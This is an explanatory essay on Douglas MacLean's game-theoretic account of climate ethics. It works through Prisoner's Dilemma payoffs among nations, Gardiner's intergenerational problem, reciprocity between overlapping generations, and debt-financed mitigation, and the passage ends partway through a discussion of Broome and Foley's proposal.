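# Douglas MacLean on the Prisoner's Dilemma, future generations and climate ethics

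## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the two problems MacLean separates

Climate ethics asks who should limit greenhouse-gas emissions, at whose expense and for whose sake. Emissions from any one country warm the whole planet, and the warming outlasts the people who caused it. In his chapter *Prisoner's Dilemmas, intergenerational asymmetry, and climate change ethics*, Douglas MacLean (2015) traces a different problem to each of these facts. The first arises among nations that are all emitting now. MacLean regards it as a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous example in game theory, which is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The second arises between people alive now and people born later, who can do nothing for us or to us in return. The chapter appeared in *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a collection that Martin Peterson edited.

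The game dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners soon afterwards, for an audience of psychologists. In the version in Peterson's *Introduction* (2015), a district attorney questions two gangsters in separate rooms. If both confess, each serves ten years; if both deny the charges, each serves two. If only one confesses, that gangster serves one year and the other serves twenty. Whatever the other does, each gangster does better by confessing, so both serve ten years when they could have served two. Peterson lists global warming, traffic jams and political power struggles among the events that people can analyze this way.

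### The game between two nations

In a simple example, two nations, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their emissions. A nation that restrains loses 1 unit, after counting any benefit to itself, and gives the other nation 3. If both restrain, each loses 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If A restrains alone, A loses 1 and B gains 3. If neither restrains, nothing changes. Game theorists call carrying on as before "defecting". The first number in each cell below is A's result.

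| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by restraining and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in either case, so it is A's dominant action, meaning one that is better for a player than any alternative whatever the others do. B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 0 when each could have had 2. A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. If restraint lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever b is larger than c and c is larger than zero.

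Adding players does not weaken the temptation to defect. Suppose that each of a hundred nations gives up 1 unit by restraining itself, and that its restraint produces 3 units of benefit, shared equally so that every nation gets 0.03. If all of them restrain themselves, each comes out 2 ahead. But a nation that restrains itself alone gives up 1 and gets back 0.03, while a nation that drops out when the other ninety-nine continue gets 2.97 and gives up nothing.

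All of this assumes a single round and no enforcement. If the same two nations meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's last move. Suppose A and B each restrain until the other defects, then defect forever. Let p be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A nation that keeps restraining can expect a total of 2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p). A nation that defects now gets 3, then 0 in every later round. Restraint pays better when p is above one third. John Nash described this policy in comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report. He noted that a fixed chance of the game's ending is equivalent to a fixed interest rate on later payoffs, so p can also stand for a nation's patience.

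Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since if two nations each expect the other always to defect, neither has a reason to change. The argument also requires that the last round not be known in advance. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. People seem to cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. In *Book review*, a discussion of Peterson's volume, Philippe van Basshuysen (2017) describes experiments by Charles Holt, Cathleen Johnson and David Schmidtz with a known last round, in which cooperation increased with the length of the game and when players were free to leave.

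A treaty has to change the payoffs, because a bare promise to restrain leaves defection dominant for a nation that has signed. If an authority could fine every defector more than 1, restraint would become dominant and the dilemma would disappear. No world government exists to collect such a fine, so in practice other nations have to impose the penalty, through a tariff or some other loss of trade. Suppose that a nation which restrains will impose a loss of 2 on one that does not, without lowering its own payoff, and that two defectors do not penalize each other. Defecting against a restrainer now yields 1, less than the 2 from restraining. Defecting against a defector still yields 0, which is better than the −1 from restraining. Each nation now does best by matching the other's choice, in what game theorists call a Stag Hunt. A nation will restrain if it is confident enough that the other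 will, so inspection and credible announcements can encourage restraint in a way they could not in the original game.

### MacLean's two claims

MacLean's first claim, which concerns space, is that climate change is a global problem and "a paradigm of what game theorists call the Prisoner's ..." For MacLean, the fundamental feature of such a case is that when each agent successfully pursues its rational best interests, the result is worse for each of them than some other possible result. This is a little wider than the definition above, because it does not require a dominant action. The encyclopedia's entry on the game gives an example with three moves in which no move is best against every move by the other player, but both players would prefer another outcome to the only stable one. Finding a country for which defection is not strictly dominant would therefore not be enough to show that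 MacLean's description is wrong.

The second claim concerns time. Each generation must decide together whether to accept some costs to reduce greater harms later, or to keep taking short-term gains and pass the problem to the next generation. MacLean says this illustrates intergenerational asymmetry, and adds that some philosophers speak of the "tyranny of the present." Because future people do not exist, they cannot bargain with us, reciprocate, compensate us, reward us or punish us.

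The list counts against using the remedies from the two-nation game here, because every remedy that made cooperation worthwhile for A and B uses at least one of the five. Nations reach treaties by bargaining. Repeated play depends on reciprocity, which means returning a benefit or a harm, and sanctions are a form of punishment. Even the simplest remedy, in which the party that gains from restraint pays the party that bears its cost, requires someone able to compensate or reward.

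Both problems are familiar, and MacLean claims to add little to the technical analysis of either. MacLean also thinks that anyone who accepts the central facts about climate change can easily formulate principles that tell us to avoid causing the worst harms and to mitigate the harms we have already set in motion. If that is right, the difficulty lies in what reasons people have to act on such principles when those affected cannot hold them to it.

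These claims, including the list of five, come from the summary Cambridge University Press published with the chapter. Van Basshuysen's review is the source for the more detailed argument about why a country gains by not cutting emissions, and for MacLean's preference for fairly low discount rates on future damage.

### A one-shot game?

Van Basshuysen treats the two problems as one, reading MacLean as arguing that climate change is a Prisoner's Dilemma that is one-shot "because future generations cannot reciprocate." The players in the review are countries. Cutting emissions would put a country at an economic disadvantage and do little for the global climate, so sticking to the status quo dominates. This is the same reasoning as in the hundred-nation calculation above. Van Basshuysen adds that cooperation is difficult to enforce because a failure to cut emissions will mainly affect future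 generations.

In the published summary, the Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to the spatial problem and the inability to reciprocate belongs to the temporal one. The review combines them, but van Basshuysen's reason, the inability to reciprocate, does not make the game among countries one-shot. France and India will deal with each other year after year, over climate and much else, and each can respond to what the other did, whether or not people in 2150 can respond. If the players are generations, the word "one-shot" suggests that a second round would help, but the later generation has no move in the first round that could affect the earlier one.

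Van Basshuysen's remark about enforcement points toward a better way to connect the two problems. In the table, A's threat to stop restraining works because it would lower B's payoff by 3. Suppose that most of those 3 units are damage that B's grandchildren would suffer, and that B's present government counts only a quarter of the total. The threatened loss is then only 0.75 to that government. Mutual restraint gives it −0.25, which is worse than the 0 it gets if nobody restrains. The two governments no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither sees a gain in mutual restraint. So the claim that nations face the dilemma depends on whose interests a nation's payoff includes. The claim is most secure if a nation is something that lasts over time and includes future citizens as well as present ones.

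### Whether nations face the dilemma

Other contributors to Peterson's volume are less ready than MacLean to find Prisoner's Dilemmas in the world. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) argue that very few detailed applications to real events succeed. Their test case is the informal truces between enemy trenches in the First World War, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained in 1984 as cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some facts fit his explanation. For example, soldiers answered breaches with limited retaliation, and veterans taught newcomers the local rules. But retaliation was typically about three times the original breach, whereas Axelrod's model calls for one-for-one retaliation. The historian Tony Ashworth, on whose research Axelrod drew, also estimated that truces held only about a quarter of the time. The repeated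 game doesn't explain why they held in those cases and not others, but Ashworth could, largely by the difference between elite and ordinary units.

Van Basshuysen notes that MacLean's chapter implicitly contradicts Northcott and Alexandrova, which seems fair on the question of how common the Prisoner's Dilemma is. Northcott and Alexandrova's main complaint, though, is about causal explanation, and someone can hold that nations face a Prisoner's Dilemma over climate change without holding that it explains the history of climate policy. Their answer to this narrower position is that advice drawn from the game is good only if the situation really has the game's payoffs. They write that payoffs in real cases rarely seem to match, often because players value the same outcome differently.

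If B's payoffs stay the same but A is a cold, rich country that gains only 0.5 from B's restraint, A ends with −0.5 when both restrain. A then prefers that nobody act, and there is no shared loss for a treaty to repair, although B might still pay A to take part. Northcott and Alexandrova mention climate only in a footnote, which addresses this question. They cite a 2007 study by Cass Sunstein as one of the few that come close to a detailed application, and report that Sunstein attributed the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 emissions treaty, partly to its lacking the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A treaty can fail for this reason even if a fairer or cheaper one would have left every party better off.

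A related worry is that the evidence fits several games. In *Theory Roulette*, Ortmann and Veit criticize the tragedy of the commons, Garrett Hardin's story of herdsmen who ruin a shared pasture by each adding cattle. They refer readers to MacLean for the proper distinction between the tragedy and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but for their own purposes they treat the tragedy as a variation of the dilemma with several agents and incremental decisions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expressed "high confidence" in 2014 that climate change is such a case. Ortmann and Veit reply that advocates are often unclear about whether the players are individuals, nations or national leaders, and that a model in which the players care somewhat about one another fits the same record of weak action. In the two-nation game, restraint is the dominant strategy for a nation that values the other's gains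 more than a third as much as its own.

They also fear that the pessimistic model could make itself true, because governments that expect others to free-ride (to enjoy the benefits of other countries' cuts without making their own) will hold back too. The fear is reasonable, but it fits poorly with a strict Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is best whatever one expects others to do. If a change in expectations alone could alter what governments do, they were already playing something closer to a Stag Hunt. The model might still do harm by teaching people to care less about others.

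The most direct challenge comes from political science, in Aklin and Mildenberger's *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; revised version published in *Global Environmental Politics*, 2020). They used quantitative data, archival work and interviews with elites to test whether fear of free-riding shapes climate policy, and found the evidence weak relative to the theory's influence. Their alternative explanation is distributive conflict within each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose.

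In a reply, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, single out two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger draw from the free-riding theory, that countries will match one another's policies and that they will do nothing without a formal agreement that limits free-riding. A single version of the game probably doesn't yield both. Matching would be expected in a repeated game, where each side responds to the other. In the one-shot game a nation defects whatever the others do, so an absence of matching supports that version. The second prediction is also too strong once nations can choose how much to cut. A government will close a dirty power station without a treaty if cleaner air at home is worth more than the closure costs, and it may still free-ride on every cut that costs more than it returns at home. Some unilateral action is therefore compatible with a great deal of free-riding.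 The archives and interviews are better evidence about free-riding than the pattern of policies, because they can help show what officials were worried about.

The two explanations can also both be true. A game among nations gives each nation a single payoff, but domestic politics determines that payoff, and a coal company may count for more than the people downwind of it. A strong coal lobby makes restraint look less attractive to the government, and the lobby can cite other countries' inaction in its favor. If free-riding is the main obstacle, governments need sanctions and inspection. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, they would do better to buy off or outvote the domestic losers. Those losers can organize now, while many of the people with most to gain from the policy have not been born.

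## How the relation between generations differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma

MacLean's remarks about future people suggest an argument with three premises and two conclusions:

1. Restraint costs the generation that practices it.
2. The benefits go mainly to people who live later.
3. People who live later cannot respond, either to reward restraint or to punish its absence.
4. Self-interest therefore gives the present generation no reason to restrain itself.
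5. The usual remedies for a Prisoner's Dilemma are also unavailable, because they depend on a response.

The first premise holds only for emissions cuts whose costs exceed their domestic benefits. There are probably many of these, since, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner points out in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), emissions come from the energy that existing economies depend on.

The claim that later people get most of the benefit depends on how long carbon dioxide lasts. Gardiner quotes estimates by the climate scientist David Archer that 17 to 33 percent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere in a thousand years, and 7 percent in a hundred thousand years. These figures show that the harm will last a very long time, but a good deal of it could still come soon. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, expected warming to pass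 2°C in the second half of this century, when many of today's children will still be alive. The premise is safest as a claim about totals, because so many people will live after us that most of the harm can fall on them even if we suffer a good deal of it ourselves.

MacLean thinks that later people cannot respond to us because they do not exist, but this reason needs a small correction. A child conceived next year does not exist now either, but may one day thank us, support us in old age or take us to court. The people of 2150 cannot do any of this because we will be dead before they can act.

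The conclusion about self-interest follows only if a generation's interests are limited to what happens to its own members while they are alive. Many people want their grandchildren to do well, and that could reasonably count as one of their interests. Even on the narrow definition, the conclusion does not weaken any moral reason for restraint.

A government can enforce limits on pollution, for example by taxing today's polluters, without any help from the people of 2150. But the present generation has no self-interested reason to impose such limits on itself. Nations in a Prisoner's Dilemma do have such a reason, because each would gain from a system that restrained them all.

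### A chain of generations

A chain of generations with the numbers from the two-nation game makes the difference clearer. The chain is an illustration, not an example of MacLean's. Suppose that the generations never meet, that restraint costs a generation 1, and that it gives the next generation 3. Any generation after the first then has these payoffs:

| | Previous generation restrained | Previous generation polluted |
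|---|---|---|
| This generation restrains | 2 | −1 |
| This generation pollutes | 3 | 0 |

A generation's payoff is 1 higher if it pollutes than if it restrains itself, whatever the previous generation did. The first generation inherits nothing from an earlier one, so it gets −1 if it restrains itself and 0 if it pollutes. Polluting is therefore the dominant action for every generation.

The chain of generations is not strictly a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the first generation does not gain from universal cooperation. If every generation pollutes, each gets 0. If every generation restrains itself, the first gets −1 and each later one gets 2. In a chain of ten, universal restraint produces a total of 17, compared with 0 for universal pollution, but the first generation still prefers universal pollution.

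The one exception in ten matters because some generation has to go first. Suppose four generations have polluted and the fifth is now deciding. It would have preferred that every generation restrain itself from the start, but that is no longer possible. If every generation restrains itself from now on, the fifth gets −1, and if none does, it gets 0. Whichever generation starts the restraint is worse off than it would have been if every generation had polluted.

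Two polluting nations can both gain by agreeing to stop, but generations could not all gain from such an agreement, even if they could make one, unless it compensated the first generation. The second generation would offer up to 3 for the first generation's restraint, and the first would accept anything above 1, but they never meet. So the complaint against a polluting generation has to be that it is wrong to deny other people 3 to save oneself 1, not that the generation defeats its own purposes.

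Threats do not help either. Two nations that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain restraint because each will stop restraining itself if the other does. Suppose the third generation will limit its pollution only if the second did. If the second pollutes, the third will too, but this harms the fourth generation rather than the second. The second keeps whatever it received from the first, and however patient it is, it has no later round in which to lose anything.

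### Gardiner's Pure Intergenerational Problem

Gardiner described a problem with this structure in 2003, comparing it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, and roughly summarized the comparison in 2006. In what he calls the Pure Intergenerational Problem, generations follow one another without overlapping, and each can pollute at the expense of later ones. His first condition is that almost every generation would rather all of them restricted pollution than all overpolluted. His second is that each generation, when it has the power to decide, prefers to overpollute whatever the others do. The chain meets both conditions, with the first generation as the exception that "almost" allows for.

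Gardiner considers the relation between generations worse than a Prisoner's Dilemma in two respects. First, each condition is worse than its counterpart in the ordinary game. The first generation has no stake in the collective outcome, and its failure to comply has a domino effect, because later generations "have no reason to comply if their predecessors do not." The obstacle to cooperation is also deeper. Players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma lack a way to penalize defection, but they can often create an institution that does so. Generations that never coexist seem unable to influence one another's behavior in this way. Second, the standard solutions are unavailable. Countries can draw on ordinary reciprocity and on their other dealings, such as trade and security, but separate generations have neither.

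The domino effect requires an extra assumption. In the chain, the second generation does better by polluting even if the first restrained itself, so restraint by the first would not have led later generations to follow. The first generation's failure affects what later generations do only if they are willing to do their part when others have done theirs, perhaps from a sense of fairness. Real people may well be willing, but Gardiner's condition that each generation prefers to overpollute whatever the others do rules this out. The rest of the comparison is sound, though the institutions and the solutions are both missing for the same reason: the generations are never alive together. "Worse" here means harder to solve. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two nuclear powers could do far more damage than a mild case of one generation passing harm to the next.

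In the generational case, however, the damage can build up. In 2022 Gardiner restated the problem as the "tyranny of the contemporary," in which each group gains a modest benefit from an activity that severely burdens every later group. Suppose every generation pollutes, and polluting benefits that generation by 1 but harms each later generation by 3. The first generation then ends up with 1, the second with −2, the third with −5 and the fourth with −8. The fourth generation still gains 1 by polluting, whatever earlier generations did.

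Delay can leave later people with only bad choices. Gardiner imagines a generation that inherits a climate past some dangerous threshold and has to emit even more to protect itself, which harms the people who come after it. If self-defense can justify harming the innocent, that generation may do nothing wrong, and the earlier generation bears additional blame for putting it in this position.

In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, a reply to critics, Gardiner (2013) rejects the label "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma." He compares using it to calling harmony, a game in which self-interest leads everyone to cooperate, a "friendly" Prisoner's Dilemma. The label matters for policy because people who think they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma will look for a deal that every party has reason to want. Gardiner instead proposes a global constitutional convention to recommend permanent institutions,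 with separate representation for people expected to live in different periods, extending centuries and probably millennia ahead. The living would have to create and obey these institutions, so the proposal depends on their caring about more than their own interests. Gardiner accepts this, writing that protecting future people requires motives not tied to one's own generation.

### Nations as guardians of the future

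Gardiner objects that the usual analysis of climate change among nations assumes away the generational problem. Analysts typically treat countries as representing "the interests of their citizens in perpetuity." On that assumption, a flood in 2150 already counts as a loss to the country deciding today. A conflict between present and future citizens cannot appear in the game, because a single player stands for both. The remaining task is to get countries to cooperate, which would benefit them all.

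If governments mainly serve the living, they may cooperate and still do too little. Suppose that each of two nations can make a fast-acting cut and a slow-acting cut. Each cut takes 1 unit of benefit from the nation that makes it and gives the other nation 3. People now alive receive 2 of those 3 units from the fast-acting cut but only 0.5 from the slow-acting one. If both nations make both cuts, each gains 4 units, counting all its present and future citizens. Governments that count only the living gain 1 unit each by exchanging fast-acting cuts and lose 0.5 each by exchanging slow-acting ones, so they will agree only to the fast-acting cuts.

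Those governments still face a real Prisoner's Dilemma over the fast-acting cut, and a good treaty could solve it. Gardiner warns that such a success would not be evidence that they were trying to solve the larger problem. MacLean can accept this because he separates the problem among nations from the problem between generations.

Gardiner finds it deeply implausible that nations are already good stewards of the future, and cites the growth of emissions since at least the 1990s. That growth cannot settle the question, because far-sighted nations caught in a Prisoner's Dilemma would keep polluting too. Problems that a country can handle by itself, such as storing its own nuclear waste, would provide better evidence, because free-riding by other countries could not explain why it neglected its descendants.

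Gardiner also suspects that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a popular model partly because it suits people alive now. It draws attention to diplomacy and scientific uncertainty, and away from what we owe to future generations. This suspicion is hard to test. People may simply use the model because, as Gardiner notes, it is standard for environmental problems in general. Many of those problems, such as overfishing, can harm the people who cause them within a few years.

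### One game or several

The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler raise a different objection, about method. Commenting on Gardiner's 2011 book, also called *A Perfect Moral Storm*, they criticize him for treating climate change as "one big game." They would use several games, each for a different aspect of the problem. They think he neglects the Stag Hunt, where players can get stuck in the worse of two stable arrangements. In their view, solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma explain how cooperation lasts, while solutions to the Stag Hunt explain how it begins.

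Gardiner replies that his account already separates several problems, including the global and the generational, and that different games may fit different problems. But two different games cannot both describe the same aspect, because a single set of payoffs cannot be both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. There are at least 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, and no reason to expect every one to match some part of the climate problem. Gardiner also observes that Smead and Sandler still call the Prisoner's Dilemma "the hard case" for cooperation and never mention the Pure Intergenerational Problem, which he had argued was harder.

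Gardiner asks why we should think that countries see strong climate action as the better arrangement, as the Stag Hunt assumes. If governments favor the living, a weak treaty may already be the best result by their own standards, as with the two governments that exchange only the fast-acting cut, and better coordination would not lead them to do more. If governments protect future citizens, they may fear catastrophe so much that only very strong action seems rational to them, and the game may be closer to harmony.

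His first point is a good one, and it means that analysts cannot choose a game for nations and a game for generations independently, because a government's concern for later people helps to determine its payoffs in the game among nations. The suggestion about harmony is less convincing. A small country that cares deeply about its descendants can do little to protect them by cutting its own emissions, so it might want strong action by everyone and still prefer not to act alone. Such a country would face a Prisoner's Dilemma even if its government were a perfect steward.

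### The same premises and advanced AI

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have reached related questions independently of MacLean. *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk* (Pitsuwan, 2022) models overlapping generations that decide, while young, whether to use a technology, such as AI, that benefits them but might cause a catastrophe. The old also suffer if the young cause a disaster, so in this model later people can harm earlier ones. A selfish generation has some reason for caution, because using the technology without mishap encourages the next generation to use it too. Some equilibria involve too much risk and others too little, and at a particular discount rate one equilibrium matches the social optimum.

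*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is about two present-day countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking on most tasks. The countries are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks; otherwise cooperation is more stable. A large enough danger can turn such a race into a Stag Hunt, in which a country does better to hold back provided that its rival does. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, this is true when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent.

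Generations may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A 55-year-old might accept a high chance of human extinction for the prospect that AI will cure aging. People born later would gain little from rushing AI development and could lose everything, and they cannot object. But an AI disaster could also kill the people who took the risk. The premise that the effects fall mainly on later people is therefore weaker for AI than for climate change, and living people have a self-interested reason for restraint that they lack in the chain of generations.

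## Whether later generations can repay earlier ones

MacLean lists five things that people who do not yet exist cannot do: bargain, reciprocate, compensate, reward and punish. All five were impossible in the chain of generations, because no generation ever met another. But real generations overlap, and living people make plans that rely on later people and leave property to them. Philosophers and economists have used each of these facts to argue that later people can repay us, or that we can collect the repayment in advance.

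### Overlapping generations

The argument about overlap grew out of a dispute over David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier treats moral rules as limits on self-interest that rational people accept because everyone does better under them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, such people cooperate only if the others will too. Kevin Sauvé objected in 1995 that this solution fails between generations, because if each generation saves for the next only when earlier ones have saved, none will ever start.

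Gauthier had pointed out that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body." Each person deals with older people and with younger ones, who will later deal with people younger still. Gustaf Arrhenius gives an example in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999). Suppose your nephew will care for your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so unless you set aside £10,000 for him, she will save her money instead of caring for you. If care would otherwise cost you more than that, you are better off setting it aside. Your nephew can therefore, in a sense, punish you for spending the money, even if you die before he is born.

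Heath (1997), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, answered Sauvé by turning Gauthier's idea into a repeated game. In Arrhenius's simplified version, people live for eighty years and one is born every twenty, so four are alive at a time. In each twenty-year period, everyone gets 2 units for each person who cooperates, and defectors get 3 more, so each person gets 3 if nobody cooperates. People always defect in their last period, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Everyone else cooperates until someone defects before their own last period, and from then on everyone defects. A person who follows this policy gets 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, a total of 27. Defecting from the start yields 7 and then 3 in each later period, a total of 16.

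This shows that younger people can reward and punish older ones while both are alive, but Heath thinks the threat reaches much further. Suppose the people alive now can use a fertilizer that increases their harvest but ruins the soil forever four periods later. The period just before the soil fails then becomes a known last round, so cooperation unravels backward from it to the present, as it would between two nations that knew when their dealings would end. Anyone who uses the fertilizer therefore destroys cooperation in their own lifetime.

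Arrhenius doubts that this backward reasoning is reliable, but his main reply is that it leaves much damage unpunished. If the soil recovers after one bad period, people have a reason to keep cooperating through that period, so cooperation does not unravel. In general, the living can go unpunished for damage that lasts up to two generations fewer than the number alive at once. With four twenty-year generations, that limit is forty years. If we divide the same eighty-year life into eight generations, the limit is sixty years, so it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of what counts as a generation.

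A generation that does permanent damage can also go unpunished. If the fertilizer reduces every later harvest but leaves cooperation worth slightly more than 3, later people will still cooperate, because they would get only 3 without it. If the damage also lowers that 3 to 0, they will cooperate even for a return of 1. Climate change looks more like this last case than like Heath's ruined soil. People on a hotter planet will need sea walls, irrigation and disaster relief, all of which require cooperation, so they are unlikely to stop cooperating in protest at what earlier generations did.

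Heath could answer that each generation can make its cooperation conditional on fair treatment of those who come later. Arrhenius objects that carrying out such a threat would be irrational, since later people would only make themselves worse off. The payoffs support Heath more than this objection suggests. Within any one period, a person gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so if everyone expects everyone else to defect once the fertilizer has come into use, nobody has a reason to cooperate. The expectation that people will carry on as before is just as stable and is better for everyone then alive, but self-interest does not determine which of the two expectations people will hold. Heath more or less admits this when he writes that the theorist is "free, quite literally, to make something up" about which policies later people would accept.

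### Pensions and the climate

Pay-as-you-go pensions are a clear example of cooperation between overlapping generations. Today's workers support today's retired people and expect the next generation of workers to support them in turn. If they refuse to pay, the next generation has a reason to refuse them. The arrangement is fragile when generations differ in size, because a large generation may do better by refusing to pay and saving for itself than by relying on a smaller one.

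It also fails if one generation asks too much. Heath used this to explain why some Canadian baby boomers wanted to leave the Canada Pension Plan in the 1990s. They had contributed so little that the plan would have required an enormous transfer from younger workers. Many boomers expected those workers to refuse, so they had a reason to leave first.

A scheme that protects the old does not automatically protect the climate, since workers could maintain a reliable pension system in an economy powered by coal. To protect both, they would have to give a generation its pension only if it had paid its parents' pensions and limited its emissions. Suppose that paying the pensions costs a generation 1, that receiving its own is worth 3, and that limiting emissions costs 1. A generation that meets both conditions ends with 1. If it pays the pensions but pollutes, it loses its own pension and ends with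 −1, and if it does neither, it gets 0. A selfish generation would then limit its emissions even if all the benefit went to people born centuries later.

But the link would be hard to maintain. Without the climate condition, each generation would end with 2 instead of 1. Workers could drop the condition and lose nothing, the retired would be at least as well off, and the people who would suffer could not object. The younger generation has a selfish reason to enforce the condition only if it expects to suffer from the emissions itself. Overlapping generations can therefore pass on a rule for as long as each wants to keep it, but they need some other reason to want it.

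### Passing on what we received

Reciprocity can be indirect. We inherited roads, vaccines and legal systems from people we cannot repay, so perhaps we should give something comparable to those who come after us. This is consistent with MacLean's list, since later people still do nothing for us, but it would give us a reason to restrain ourselves. It could also extend to any later generation, however distant, if each one gives to the next.

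Reciprocity cannot explain why the first generation in such a chain should give, because that generation has received nothing to repay. Its members may have loved their children, or thought it wrong to leave them with nothing. But either reason would apply equally to every later generation, so reciprocity would add less to the case for giving than it seemed to.

Much of what we inherited wasn't really meant as a gift. The people who built the first railways mainly wanted to travel and move goods, and the tracks happened to outlast them. It is not obvious that we owe strangers in 2150 a sacrifice in return for a by-product. Even a real gift may not create a debt to a third party. If a friend buys you lunch and then leaves the country for good, you probably don't owe a stranger lunch instead.

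The giver also cannot do much to enforce the duty. A grandmother can threaten to disinherit a daughter who is squandering money meant for the granddaughter, but the threat ends when the grandmother hands over the money or dies.

Gosseries (2011), in *A Justiça Intergeracional e A Metáfora do Refúgio de Montanha*, describes another weakness of indirect reciprocity. He compares generations to hikers who stay, one party after another, in a mountain hut that has no warden. One rule in such huts is to leave the place as you found it, and another is to leave it clean and tidy. Indirect reciprocity resembles the first rule, because what we owe depends on what we received. If one party leaves a mess, the next must not make it worse, but it has no duty to clean up. Likewise, a generation that inherits a damaged climate would owe its successors no better.

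A fixed standard, such as leaving enough for everyone's basic needs, still applies in full when one generation fails to meet it. But Gosseries notes that it puts the whole burden of making up the shortfall on the next generation. He is also skeptical that overlap between generations can solve this problem, because only a few generations ever overlap.

### What we gain from expecting descendants

People who do not exist yet may still benefit us, because we expect them to exist. The Channel Tunnel, built between 1988 and 1994, cost £9.5 billion, about 80 percent of which came from lenders. The company, whose concession eventually ran to 99 years, did not pay a dividend until 2009. Investors were counting partly on passengers who had not been born, and thanks to that expectation more than 15,000 people had work. Drug companies fund research for similar reasons, and governments can borrow for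 long periods because lenders expect there to be future taxpayers.

We leave later people a livable world, and the prospect of their living in it supports our jobs and savings. If this support counts as a reward, the exchange is direct reciprocity, and MacLean's premise is false even in the present. Samuel Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is related, but it concerns what we value, while this argument concerns income.

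We may even benefit from people whose lives will not overlap with ours. Suppose astronomers discover that the sun will explode in 2100. By 2070, middle-aged people would have few children and little hope of long-term credit, so they might see no point in repaying their predecessors' debts. Someone considering buying a thirty-year bond in 2040 could foresee this and would be wise to spend the money instead. The absence of a twenty-second century would therefore make people poorer in 2040, including many who would never have met anyone born in that century.

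The example makes a good case that we need some later people to exist, but it is less clear that it gives us a reason to leave them a good climate. They would have to be prosperous enough to continue the projects we have invested in, but that standard could be quite low. Pretis and colleagues estimated in 2018 that average income per person in 2100 would be about 5 percent lower with 2°C of warming than with 1.5°C. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year for 75 years, people will be about 4.4 times as rich as they are now. With 5 percent less income, they would still be about 4.2 times as rich, which should be enough to keep paying tolls and taxes.

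One reply is that nobody can tell which projects a poorer generation would abandon, so even moderate damage makes every long investment riskier. This argument seems right for investments that mature within a few decades, but it weakens quickly over longer periods. An investor who wants a return of 5 percent a year will pay only 76 cents today for $100 due in a century. All investors would also share the benefit of preventing the damage, so selfish ones would still be tempted to free-ride.

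More fundamentally, the benefit comes from our expectations, not from anything later people do. We would get it even if the expectations were false, as long as nobody found out in time. Later people cannot withhold it if we treat them badly, although we might lose confidence if we foresaw their poverty. That gives us a reason to avoid economic collapse, but it doesn't give later people any power to bargain for more.

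Later people could respond to what we actually did if, as many philosophers think, a person's interests can outlast their life. For example, a director of commercial films might always want the respect of critics and never get it. A few years after her death, critics might decide that her films are masterpieces. If this makes her life go better, later people can reward the dead, and presumably punish them too, by condemning them or abandoning what they cared about.

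In principle, this could work for as long as people are remembered. But it requires that something can be good or bad for us without affecting our experience, and anyone who thinks only experiences matter to well-being will reject that. Most people also care much more about what happens during their lives than about their reputations afterwards, and few of today's drivers and power-plant owners will be famous enough for people in 2300 to condemn individually. Posthumous interests are therefore a weak general basis for climate policy, even if they matter a great deal to some presidents.

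### Paying for mitigation with debt

The challenge with the most direct policy consequences concerns compensation. In *A World Climate Bank*, John Broome and Duncan Foley (2016) argue that the world can control climate change without a sacrifice by anyone in any generation. In their analogy, smog from Windward Island blows onto Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is so strong that they can send nothing back. The Windward Islanders would therefore have to reduce their smog at their own expense, unless they already float regular gifts downwind. In that case, they can keep some of the gifts as payment.

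We are in a similar position, according to Broome and Foley, because we leave later people roads, cities and natural resources as well as carbon dioxide. Suppose we spend 1 unit on clean energy worth 3 to later people instead of on roads worth 1.5 to them. Our consumption is unchanged and they gain 1.5. The effect is the same as if later people had paid us, although strictly speaking they have not compensated us, since we have only left them less of something else. This can work for people as far in the future as the things we leave behind will last.

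Broome and Foley's plan works even for a generation that cares only about itself, because a generation in the middle can pass the payment back. Suppose that generation A harms generation C, which it never meets, and that generation B overlaps with both. B pays A a larger pension in return for providing a cleaner climate. C, which receives the cleaner climate, later pays B a larger pension, so B comes out even.

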